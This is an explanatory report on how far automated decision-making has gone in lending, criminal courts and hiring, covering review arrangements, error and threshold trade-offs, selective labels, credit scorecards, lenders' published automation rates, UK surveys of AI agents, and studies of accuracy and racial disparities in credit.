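# Automated decisions in lending, courts and hiring: how far automation has gone and where people still review

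## What makes a decision fully automated?

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make, or help make, a decision about someone, such as whether a bank lends her money, a court releases him before trial or an employer calls her to interview. In all three fields, the systems turn recorded facts about someone into a score, rank or category. This represents a prediction that the borrower will default, that the defendant will miss a court date or reoffend, or that the candidate will do the job badly. Organisations differ in how they use these predictions, and above all in whether a person looks at the case before the prediction has consequences.

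A decision is fully automated when a system's output takes effect on a person without anyone examining that person's case first, however simple or sophisticated the system is. *What is ADM?* (automated decision-making), draft guidance published in March 2026 by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), likewise says that a system can qualify without using artificial intelligence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts, most of it American, and finds that the instruments mostly use older statistical methods. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), combines nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up easily. If a court jailed people on that sum alone, the decision would be fully automated. A judge who weighs a model's output before ruling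 is still making the decision herself, even if the model is much more complex than the PSA.

### The steps of a decision

When someone applies for a personal loan, people or software have to collect data on the applicant's income, debts and past repayments, predict how likely the applicant is to default, and compare that probability with a cut-off. They then have to decide whether to lend, pay the money or send the refusal, and hear any challenge from the applicant.

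*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out an action entirely by itself once a user has chosen it (level ten on a ten-level scale), but only suggests what the user might learn from the data (level four).

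The cut-off is a separate step because it turns a prediction into a policy. In Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb place judgment between prediction and action. A doctor predicts what each treatment would lead to, then uses judgment to weigh those results for a patient of a certain age with a certain family. In lending, a model may predict that an applicant has a 35% chance of default, but treating 35% as too high is a choice about which mistakes to accept. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore class the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical. A person made that judgment once, in advance, for all applicants, when the lender wrote the cut-off into its software. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* does not count this kind of design work as involvement in a decision, because it happens long before any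 candidate applies and cannot alter a particular outcome.

Automation can stop at any of the six steps. Software may only pull a credit file for a loan officer to read. It may also estimate the probability of default, or compare that probability with the cut-off and show the officer only a red or green label. It may refuse the loan and leave an employee to post the letter, so that a person takes part without making the decision. If the software sends the letter too, the first person to read the file is the one who handles the complaint. A lender can also automate the reply to the complaint, or provide no way to complain.

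### Five arrangements

These stopping points produce five common arrangements. Decision support leaves the most to people, since the system supplies only a score, rank or recommendation and a person makes the decision. An American judge who receives a PSA score at a bail hearing can follow it, discount it or ignore it, and can consider things the score leaves out, such as a defendant's remorse.

In a second arrangement, the system proposes an outcome for every case, and nothing happens until a person approves it. The ICO describes a recruiter whose software ranks candidates on their interview answers. The recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, along with the CVs, and then decides whether each candidate goes forward. Both this arrangement and decision support put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an individual decision takes effect. If that person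 departs from the system's recommendation, this is called an override.

Lending suits an arrangement in which people see only referred cases. Suppose a lender's software approves every applicant whose predicted chance of default is below 15% and refuses every applicant above 50%. An underwriter, an employee who assesses loans by hand, decides the cases in between, known as the referral band. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the expert who reviews borderline cases as one of several people among whom an organisation may divide the oversight of a system. Decisions outside the band are fully automated, so how much of the lending is automated depends on the share of applicants who fall outside it.

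Under full automation with review on request, the decision takes effect first and a person looks at it only if someone objects. For example, a graduate who fails an online test might be rejected automatically and receive an email with instructions for asking a recruiter to reconsider. The arrangement works only for people who know they have something to object to. Many of the British employers described in the ICO's *Key findings* had procedures for contesting a hiring decision, but most of the privacy notices the regulator read were too vague for candidates to learn how the employer was using automation.

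The remaining category is full automation without review. Many application forms open with yes-or-no questions that recruiters call kill questions, such as whether the candidate has the right to work in the UK or holds the required qualification. A "no" ends the application. The ICO does not regard this result as a decision, because the software enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. That may be a sensible line for a regulator to draw, but when an applicant clicks the wrong box, the system's output still takes effect without anyone checking it, and no one will check it later if the employer offers no way to have the rejection reconsidered.

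Even when no one reviews individual decisions, people may monitor the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can halt or correct a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers track results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system when those results go wrong. A bank that audits its refusals every quarter helps the next quarter's applicants, but it has not reviewed any individual applicant's case.

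### When the arrangement on paper misleads

A machine can make most of an organisation's decisions even when a person is formally responsible for each one. The ICO gives the example of a hiring tool that marks candidates red, amber or green and lets the manager read each candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice starts with the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The tool is officially decision support, and it works that way for the greens, but the rejections of the reds are fully automated even though the manager clicks to confirm them.

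Employers buy ranking tools mostly to save reading time. One company in the ICO's account receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles, so it rejects about 99 of every 100. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours. A recruiter who reads only the 500 top-ranked applications spends 25 hours and saves 475. The recruiter may choose carefully among those 500, but has left the other 9,500 rejections to the ranking.

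These cases come from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on voluntary conversations between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the report's *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers. Most thought it unlikely that they were making automated decisions in the legal sense, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. This shows how easily an employer can misdescribe its own process, but it is not an estimate of how common the practice is among British employers. The ICO chose these 37 because their websites or their suppliers' case studies suggested automated recruitment, and it carried out no audit.

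Some of the confusion is about what counts as the decision. Hiring involves several, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* treats shortlisting, recommending for interview and rejecting as separate decisions. An employer can truthfully report that a panel of three people chose the new accountant, even if software alone chose the eight candidates the panel met. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a law firm's commentary on the findings, warns employers not to assume that a manager's look at the shortlist counts as human review of the earlier steps.

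A signature on every file would not prove that people were meaningfully involved in the decisions. Meaningful involvement requires a reviewer with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. Even reviewers with all three may follow a machine when other evidence should have led them to a different decision, a tendency known as automation bias. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave reviewers responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent.

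### Counting the errors

Whether the lack of a human reviewer matters depends on how often the system is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 200 of them would default if they got it. The lender's system flags 250 applicants as likely defaulters, and the lender refuses them. Of those 250, 120 would have defaulted.

The other 130 would have repaid. They are false positives, because the system wrongly predicted that they would default. The system caught 120 of the 200 applicants who would default, and the 80 it missed are false negatives. The rate for each error is its count divided by the number of applicants for whom that error was possible. The false positive rate is therefore 130 of the 800 applicants who would repay, or 16.25%, and the false negative rate is 80 of the 200 who would default, or 40%. Dividing the false positives by the number of refusals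 gives a different and often more striking figure, because 130 of the 250 refusals, or 52%, went to people who would have repaid.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide here. The system correctly classifies 120 defaulters and 670 repayers out of 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 79%. A lender that flagged nobody would be correct for all 800 repayers and reach 80%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts, where a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend.

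The lender can change both error rates without touching the model, by moving the cut-off. Suppose that the same scores give these results:

| Applicants flagged | Would default | False positives | False negatives | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 100 | 60 | 40 | 140 | 5% | 70% |
| Riskiest 250 | 120 | 130 | 80 | 16.25% | 40% |
| Riskiest 400 | 160 | 240 | 40 | 30% | 20% |

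The lender avoids 100 more defaults in the bottom row than in the top, but turns away 200 more people who would have repaid. If a default costs it $5,000 and a sound loan earns it $500, its errors cost $720,000 in the top row, $465,000 in the middle and $320,000 at the bottom, so it will favour the strictest of the three. These totals leave out any harm to the applicants it refuses. Judges face the same trade-off without a dollar figure for each kind of error. A stricter judge releases fewer people who go on to offend, but jails more who would have stayed out of trouble.

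The table also shows the limits of a referral band. If the lender automatically refuses the riskiest 100 applicants, approves the safest 600 and sends the 300 in between to an underwriter, even an underwriter who never made a mistake could not help the 40 applicants who were automatically refused but would have repaid, or prevent the 40 defaults among the automatic approvals. The underwriter can still correct both kinds of error within the band, whereas a recruiter who reads only the top-ranked files can catch weak candidates whom the system rated too highly, but not good ones whom it rated too low.

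Error rates depend on the cut-off, so researchers often compare models by AUC (area under the curve), which does not. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, pairing each of the 200 defaulters with each of the 800 repayers gives 160,000 pairs. If the model ranks people only by the table's four risk groups, and a pair in the same group counts as half, the defaulter ranks as riskier in 125,500 pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.78.

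A model can rank people well and still get their probabilities wrong. It is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If 60 of the 100 riskiest applicants would default, a calibrated model gives them an average default probability of 60%. Halving every probability would leave the order of the applicants and the AUC unchanged, but a lender with a 50% cut-off would then approve many people it meant to refuse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that few validation studies of court instruments report calibration.

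### Outcomes that nobody observes

No real lender could fill in that table, because it never learns whether the 250 applicants it refused would have repaid. It sees only that 80 of the other 750 default. If all 250 would have defaulted, the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 80/330, or 24%. If all 250 would have repaid, the rates are 27% and 100%. The lender's records are consistent with both cases and with anything in between.

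Outcomes are seen only for people who were approved, released or hired, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of bail, where detention prevents the behaviour that the risk score is meant to predict, and of banks, which never see repayment on the loans they deny. Consumer lenders see even fewer outcomes because, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out, the applicant must also have accepted the terms offered. Employers can measure the work of the people they hired but don't know how the rejected candidates would have performed.

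Approved applicants show how refused applicants with the same recorded facts would have behaved only if the person deciding had no relevant information beyond the record. A judge may detain one of two defendants with identical files because of something she saw in the courtroom, and the released defendant's behavior is then a poor guide to what the detained one would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this hidden information as a further difficulty on top of the missing outcomes. Without the assumption that the record captures what mattered, its method in general gives a range rather than a single estimate. Some court studies can learn more because cases are randomly assigned to judges, and a lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have held. Even these studies have no outcomes after release for defendants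 whom every judge would detain.

Retraining a model only on the cases it accepted can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which everyone the model accepts has the same outcome. Retraining on those people alone pushes the model's parameter to the largest value allowed, whatever the rejected people would have done. Ordinary business records are skewed in a similar way. A lender's accounts show which borrowers defaulted, and the news may report that a released defendant reoffended, but there is no evidence of a mistake when a lender rejects an applicant who would have repaid or a court detains a defendant who would have returned for trial.

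## How much of lending is decided without a person?

Software can handle a small consumer loan from application to payout, and some American lenders report that it does so for most of the loans they make. An underwriter usually still reviews mortgages and large business loans, though software does much of the assessment. Published figures are hard to combine into one percentage for all lending because some count completed loans, while others count pieces of software or the firms that use them.

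### From application to decision

Someone applying for a personal loan enters her name, address, income, housing costs and the amount she wants. The lender's software uses these details to find her file at a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments from many lenders. The file lists her open accounts, how much of her card limits she uses, any missed payments and how many lenders have recently checked her record. Some lenders also look at her bank account. *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) quotes Joshua Chananie, an American accounting adviser, who describes banks adding recent spending and current transactions to older credit histories.

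A model then turns these facts into an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The traditional model is a scorecard, which adds up points. Many lenders now use machine learning instead, often gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of British financial firms, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, making up 32% of all reported uses of AI.

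The software also applies policy rules, which hold whatever the score. A lender might refuse anyone who is currently bankrupt, or anyone whose repayments would take up more than a set share of income. Other rules send the case to an employee, for example when the address on the form does not match the bureau's file. If no rule decides the case, the software compares the score with the lender's cut-offs and approves, declines or refers the application. It usually also sets the interest rate and credit limit for approved applicants.

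Lenders refer many applications to employees for reasons that have little to do with judging risk. The lender may only want proof of income, and an employee who checks that a payslip is genuine does not decide whether the applicant is a good borrower. A lender can therefore involve people in many of its loans and still leave almost all credit decisions to software.

### How a scorecard adds up

The points on a scorecard usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that fits weights to the records of past borrowers. It works with odds. If 16 of every 17 similar borrowers repay, the odds of repayment are 16 to 1. The method estimates the natural logarithm of the odds, because on that scale the contribution of each fact can simply be added to the others:

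ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here p is the probability of repayment, each x is 1 if a fact is true of the applicant and 0 if not, and each b is a weight.

Log-odds are awkward to read, so lenders convert them to a more convenient scale. Suppose a lender decides that 500 points will mean even odds and that every extra 20 points will double the odds. Doubling the odds adds 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the log-odds, so one unit of log-odds is worth 20 / 0.693, or 28.85 points. The score is then 500 + 28.85 × log-odds. With some invented weights, the scorecard looks like this:

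| Fact about the applicant | Weight in log-odds | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | 1.5 | 543 |
| No missed payment in the past two years | +1.2 | +35 |
| Card balances below 30% of limits | +0.6 | +17 |
| More than three recent applications for credit | −0.5 | −14 |

An applicant to whom all three facts apply scores 581. Her log-odds of repaying are 2.8, which means odds of about 16 to 1 and a 5.7% chance of default. A second applicant has the same record except for one missed payment last year. He scores 546, with odds of about 5 to 1 and a 16.8% chance of default.

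The lender imagined earlier, which approves applicants below a 15% chance of default and refuses those above 50%, would set its cut-offs at 550 points for approval and 500 for refusal. Its software would approve the first applicant without anyone reading her file. The second applicant is four points short of approval, so his application would go to an underwriter.

Staff can see from the table that the missed payment took 35 points off his score, which helps if the lender has to explain a refusal. A gradient-boosted model has no such table, and a missed payment might count heavily against someone with a single account but hardly at all against someone with twenty years of repayments. Lenders who use these models rely on separate methods to estimate how much each fact contributed to a result. In the Bank of England's survey, 81% of the firms that used AI also used such methods.

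### What the lenders' figures count

The highest published automation rate comes from Upstart (2026), an American company that runs a lending marketplace for more than 100 banks and credit unions. It says more than 90% of its loans are "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". The share was 91% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier, while the number of loans grew by half. Upstart again reported more than 90% with its third-quarter results in November. The loans are mostly small. The company arranged 558,014 in the second quarter, averaging about $7,600.

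Upstart calculates this rate by dividing the number of loans it completed without needing a person by the total number it completed. A personal loan counts as automated only if no employee had to step in between the first request for an interest rate and the payment of the money, so a single manual check of a payslip would disqualify it. The test is easier for car loans and home-equity credit lines, which let owners borrow against their homes. These count once the software has approved them, because local rules and outside parties require human action before the borrower gets the money. The definition covers only human involvement that Upstart itself requires, so extra checks by a partner bank's staff would not lower the rate.

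The 91% automation rate leaves out everyone who did not get a loan. Only 19.7% of rate requests in that quarter led to a loan. Of every 100 requests, about 18 became fully automated loans, two became loans that involved an employee, and 80 did not lead to a loan. Those 80 include people the software turned down, people who disliked the rate they were offered, and people who gave up partway through. Upstart does not report how many belong to each group, or whether anyone reviewed the refusals. Software probably made nearly all the refusals, since a lender has little reason to pay staff to read applications it expects to reject, but this is a guess, and the 91% figure is not evidence for it.

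Counting only completed loans can also overstate how much of the process is automated. Suppose 100 applicants pass automatically and take their loans, while another 20 have to send documents to an employee. Ten of those 20 give up and the other ten take their loans. The lender reports that 91% of its 110 completed loans were fully automated, even though 17% of applicants had to send documents to an employee.

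OppFi, another American online lender, reported a lower rate for the fourth quarter of 2025. PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations* quotes its chief executive, Todd Schwartz, as telling analysts that the "auto-approval rate" was 79%. The article describes this as software approving nearly four out of five applications. Schwartz did not say what the 79% was a share of, and he may have meant approvals. If 1,000 people apply and the lender approves 300, 79% of approvals is 237 people, while 79% of applications would be 790. Either way, the rate does not show whether a person reviewed the refusals.

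Both companies reported these figures to investors, who tend to favor lenders that can grow without hiring more staff, and Upstart labels its operating figures unaudited. The figures are good evidence that a lender can make many small loans with very few people. They are not representative of consumer lending as a whole, because both companies built their businesses around automation.

### The British 2%

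A survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, found that about 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only about 2% were fully autonomous. The survey had 118 respondents, 50 of them UK banks. In International Finance's *Are humans making way for AI loan officers?*, Wahyu Jatmiko, who teaches banking and finance at the University of Southampton, cites both figures to support his view that AI enhances lenders' judgement and does not replace it.

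Both numbers cover every use of AI the firms reported, including cybersecurity and fraud detection, not just lending. Operations and IT accounted for about 22% of the uses and retail banking for 11%. Each use also counts once, however many customers it affects. A bank with 50 uses of AI, only one of them fully autonomous, would have a rate of 2% even if that one system decided every personal loan the bank made.

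The middle category also includes a good deal of automation. Of the uses with some automated decision-making, firms described 24% as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software makes a range of decisions alone while people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. A lender with a referral band could fairly describe its system this way even if it sent only one application in ten to an underwriter and let the software decide the other nine alone.

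The survey may also miss some of the oldest automation. The regulators defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, and a firm could reasonably decide that a scorecard, which is a table of points, does not qualify. Some firms did report linear models, which include logistic regression, so the survey probably counted at least a few scorecards.

Jatmiko also estimates that roughly 15% of firms use AI directly in credit underwriting. This is closer to measuring how much lending is automated, but it is one academic's estimate, and it counts firms rather than decisions. A few large lenders could use such systems to make most of a country's consumer loans even if the share of firms using them stayed low.

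The two regulators published a new edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. It also contains a figure of 2%, but this measures something different from the 2% in the 2024 edition, which was a share of all AI uses. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 2% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, or about two firms, had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy. Agents are systems that carry out tasks over several steps, often by operating other software. Because the new figure covers only agents, it would not include a firm that approved every loan with a conventional scoring model. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole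 sector.

### Mortgages

Many American lenders sell their mortgages soon after making them. The two main buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, provide the software that lenders use to check whether a loan qualifies for purchase: Desktop Underwriter for Fannie Mae and Loan Product Advisor for Freddie Mac. The lender submits the application and the borrower's credit reports, and the software assesses the risk of default from facts such as the borrower's credit record, debts, income and savings, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. It also checks the loan against the buyer's other rules.

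Desktop Underwriter gives four main results. "Approve/Eligible" means the loan passes both tests. "Approve/Ineligible" means the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks another rule, perhaps because it is larger than Fannie Mae may buy. "Refer with Caution" means the software could not recommend approval, and "Out of Scope" means it does not handle that kind of loan. Loan Product Advisor sorts loans by risk into "Accept" and "Caution".

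A loan can still be made after a referral. The lender can have an underwriter assess it by hand, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac may buy it if it meets their separate rules for manual underwriting. The lender can also look for another buyer or keep the loan on its own books.

An "Approve" or "Accept" means the loan would be acceptable if the submitted facts are true, but it does not commit the lender to making the loan. Staff still have to check that payslips, tax returns and bank statements support the figures, and meet any conditions the software has attached. A lender that gets this wrong may have to buy the loan back. Software is taking over part of the checking, since both companies now let lenders confirm some borrowers' income from electronic records and accept some homes' values without a new appraisal.

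Software does much of the risk assessment for most American mortgages, while people verify the facts and make the final decision. Credit cards need much less human review. The issuer has no house to value, and it can give a customer it is unsure about a low limit at first, which reduces how much it can lose, and raise the limit later.

### Where lenders keep underwriters

The size of the loan matters because a review costs about the same for any size of loan. Suppose an underwriter's review costs $60 and stops one bad loan in every 200 that the software would have approved. If a default on a personal loan costs the lender $5,000, the review saves an average of $25 per application, which is less than it costs. If a default on a mortgage costs $80,000, the same review saves an average of $400. The lender could still save money by reviewing personal loans if it reviewed only applicants near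 the cut-off, where the software is more often wrong. This is the main argument for a referral band.

Irregular documents are another reason to keep human reviewers. Software can read an employee's steady salary from a payslip, but a self-employed builder may have had one very good year and one poor one, and someone has to decide which to treat as normal. Jatmiko gives a hypothetical example from business lending, in which a small firm has strong long-term contracts but reports losses after a supply disruption. An underwriter could consider the future income from those contracts, whereas a model trained on past defaults might score the firm only on its recent losses. The example explains why a bank would want an underwriter to read the file, but it does not show that underwriters get such cases right, since the owner of a failing business can also tell a persuasive story about next year.

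Some lenders also automate business loans if the loans are small and similar enough. PYMNTS lists Enova, an American online lender, among the companies that it says have grown through automated underwriting. Enova made $1.6 billion of small-business loans in the fourth quarter of 2025, but the article doesn't say what share of them was automated.

Large commercial loans are harder to automate because there are so few of them. A model learns from past defaults, and a bank with 300 office-building loans and a 1% annual default rate has about three defaults a year. Ten years of records would contain about 30, spread over different interest rates and property markets, and the model would have to estimate a dozen or more weights from them. A card issuer with a million customers and the same default rate gets 10,000 examples every year.

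People also keep control of loan-loss estimates, which determine how much money a bank sets aside for loans that may not be repaid. Accounting advisers told Lugo in July 2026 that American banks were using AI to refresh borrowers' credit scores, update the value of collateral and match terms across loan documents, but typically not to decide how much to set aside. They were giving their impressions, not the results of a survey of banks. One adviser, Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly, said a bank has to show regulators and auditors which factors went into the estimate and why it differs from one loan to the next. He expected regulators to want AI estimates run alongside a bank's existing methods for a long time before fully trusting them.

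Banks have less to gain from automating approval of the allowance for loan losses than from automating consumer lending. A bank makes thousands of small loans but prepares only one set of accounts each quarter, so removing the people who approve the allowance would save little, and an error in it could misstate the bank's profits. The allowance also covers a whole portfolio and does not determine whether any particular person gets a loan.

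### Language models and agents

The automation described so far uses scorecards and conventional machine learning. Language models, which can read and write ordinary text, have since spread quickly through finance, but mostly into other work. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems in the survey. In the 2024 survey, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of uses. The two surveys used different categories, so these figures give a rough measure of growth. Operations and IT remained the largest area, with about 31% of systems.

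DIGIT reports that, of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Firms could give more than one answer. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Loan approval presumably belongs to the last of these, so few of these British firms had handed that decision to an agent or planned to within a year.

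This caution applies specifically to agents. A lender that refuses to let an agent approve a loan may still let a scoring model approve thousands a day. The lender can test the scoring model on years of past loans and knows that the same facts will produce the same score. An agent that reads free text and chooses its own steps is harder to test this way.

Regulators expect firms to delegate more to automated systems. The FCA's *Mills Review*, a 2026 study of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services in Britain, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, though this description is of retail finance in general, not lending specifically. Firms' checks may not be keeping up. In the 2026 survey, 94% of the full respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

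Even an agent that only supports decisions can change who gets a loan. A lender might use one to read an applicant's bank statements and enter her monthly income into the scoring system. If the agent misses a second salary, she may fail the affordability rule, and the lender's software will refuse her without anyone opening the statements. An underwriter reviewing a business loan can also turn it down because of an agent's mistake, if he has time to read only the agent's two-page summary of a long file and the summary omits the contract that would have justified the loan.

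## How accurate are automated credit decisions, and who bears the errors?

In a large randomised experiment with car loans, the loans chosen by software defaulted less often and earned more than those chosen by human underwriters. Credit scores are less accurate, though, for people with short or damaged credit records. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears most of the harm. The lender has little reason to avoid this mistake, because it usually loses far more from a default than from turning away a good customer.

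### The break-even rule

Suppose a lender makes a profit m on a loan that the borrower repays and loses L on a loan that defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit is

(1 − p)m − pL

The lender breaks even when this equals zero, which happens when p = m / (m + L). On average, it gains only by approving applicants below that probability. With m = $100 and L = $900, the limit is 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

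An applicant with a 12% chance of default will probably repay, but the lender does better by refusing her. Of 100 such applicants, 88 would repay and bring in $8,800, while 12 would default and cost $10,800. Refusing all 100 saves the lender $2,000 but turns away 88 people who would have repaid. At the break-even limit, a 10% chance of default, the lender turns away nine good borrowers for every default it avoids. That ratio is L / m, the loss on a default divided by the profit on a sound loan, so a lender with a higher L / m will accept more wrongful refusals.

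The rule also explains why the lender in the earlier table preferred the strictest cut-off. The lender earned $500 on a sound loan and lost $5,000 on a default, so its limit was a default rate of about 9%. The 600 applicants it approved had a default rate of just under 7%, while even the safest risk group it refused had a rate of 27%.

Blattner and Nelson (2021) use a fuller version of the same calculation in *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of the US mortgage market. Their lender earns fees and interest, pays the other costs of making the loan, and stands to lose a certain amount, its exposure, if the borrower stops paying. The limit is fees plus interest minus other costs, all divided by the exposure. In the simpler version, the numerator is m and the exposure is m + L, because a default turns a gain of m into a loss of L.

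A lender can therefore raise its limit by passing on some of the risk. If it sells the loan on terms that cut its loss from $900 to $400, it can approve applicants with up to a 20% chance of default. It can also raise the limit by charging more. Doubling its profit to $200 while the loss stays at $900 raises the limit to about 18%, although a more expensive loan is harder to repay and the safest applicants may borrow elsewhere.

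None of these calculations includes the costs to the applicant. As an invented example, suppose a wrongly refused applicant borrows elsewhere and pays $400 more in interest, while a borrower who defaults suffers $600 of harm from collection fees and a damaged record. A wrongful refusal then costs the lender and applicant $500 together, and a default costs them $1,500. The limit that minimises their combined cost is 25%, compared with 10% for the lender's cost alone. If a default did more than $3,600 of harm to the borrower, the combined limit would fall below 10%, and a lender using the 10% limit would be approving too many people.

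Lenders' own records can't show which applicants were wrongly refused, because lenders don't observe whether the people they rejected would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem. Blattner and Nelson got a partial view by tracking mortgage applicants' other debts, since more than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or card. Rejected applicants defaulted on those debts more often than approved applicants did, so the lenders were responding to real differences in risk. Few lenders have a commercial reason to track the other debts of people they reject.

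### Software against underwriters

Lenders tend to give the easy applications to software and the hard ones to people, so a plain comparison of their results would be misleading. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) avoids this problem with an experiment in car lending that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to either a human underwriter or fully automated underwriting. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 loans from the human underwriters defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 from the software would.

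The software's loans also carried higher interest rates, so borrowers probably paid for some of the extra profit. But higher rates can't explain the lower defaults, since a more expensive loan is normally harder to repay.

On simple, low-risk loans, people did about as well as the software. Their results got worse as the loans became riskier or more complex, while the software's stayed fairly stable. This is a concern for lenders that use a referral band, because they send people the applications that are hard to judge. But the experiment compared people alone with software alone, so it did not test underwriters who see the model's estimate and can override it.

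Difficult loans may have gone badly because they involve too many facts for a person to combine consistently. Jansen and colleagues describe how the lender gave its underwriters guidelines for valuing risk factors, such as credit score and income, to make those factors easier to interpret. Rules simple enough for a person to apply will miss some combinations of facts.

Incentives may also explain part of the gap between people and software, which was larger near thresholds where an underwriter's interests could conflict with the lender's. Indarte (2021), an economist who discussed an early version of the study, summarised this as people doing worse where they had most to gain from strategic manipulation. For instance, a car dealer who will lose a sale if an application fails might press an underwriter to be lenient on a borderline case. If incentives do contribute to the gap, a lender could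 narrow it by paying or supervising its underwriters differently.

Both main results cover only loans that were made, so they give no false positive rate for the people or the software. A lender can also lower its default rate by approving fewer applicants, without getting better at predicting who will repay. Although the experiment was published later, the working paper dates from 2020, so the software was not one of today's language models.

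*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) estimates that adopting automated credit scoring raised a large car-finance company's profits by roughly $1,000 a loan. The company gained about as much from offering more generous loans to low-risk borrowers as from screening out high-risk ones. Some borrowers therefore benefited from the greater accuracy, while others did not get loans they would previously have received.

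### Loans with no default risk

Automation can also change who gets credit without predicting anything. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made pandemic loans to small American businesses in 2020 and 2021. A firm's payroll determined the size of its loan, and the federal government guaranteed the full amount, so lenders had no default risk to assess. But many received far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve. The automation did clerical work, such as taking in applications and verifying payrolls.

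Online lenders known as fintechs had the most automated systems, and 26.5% of their loans under the programme went to Black-owned firms. The share was 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks, which had the least automation. Fintechs made 17.4% of the programme's loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms.

These shares partly reflect which firms applied where, so the banks that changed their methods provide better evidence. Several smaller banks automated during the programme by handing their processing to a software company. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms, previously 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to comparable banks that did not automate. Some of the increase arose because automated lenders can afford to make smaller loans and can serve areas where they have no branch. After Howell and colleagues adjusted for loan size, location and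 other firm characteristics, an effect of 4.3 points remained.

They also used about 280,000 completed applications from Lendio, an online marketplace where applicants could not choose their lender and were sent to banks and fintechs almost at random. Fintechs were as likely to lend to Black-owned firms as to others. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan, and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan under the programme from any lender. These errors came from a mostly human process and affected applicants who posed no default risk to the lender.

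Howell and colleagues attribute part of the gap to discrimination. Loan officers usually saw the owner's name and location, and automation raised lending to Black-owned firms more in places with greater racial prejudice, which the researchers measured with data such as biased Google searches and tests of attitudes. They also used name and location to predict most owners' race, but the results held among borrowers who had reported their own race. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, and another was an unpaid contractor there.

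The study is strong evidence that people can introduce unfairness when they handle applications. It does not show that credit scores are equally accurate for every group, because nobody in the programme needed a credit score to decide whether a loan was safe.

### How a better model can cost people loans

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used US mortgage data to compare traditional default models with machine learning models and study how better technology would affect different racial groups. A machine learning model can find relationships that a simpler model misses. It can also "triangulate", reconstructing an excluded characteristic such as race from a combination of permitted facts. Blattner and Nelson cite a 2020 version of the study as a warning that machine learning can reduce loan approvals for disadvantaged groups.

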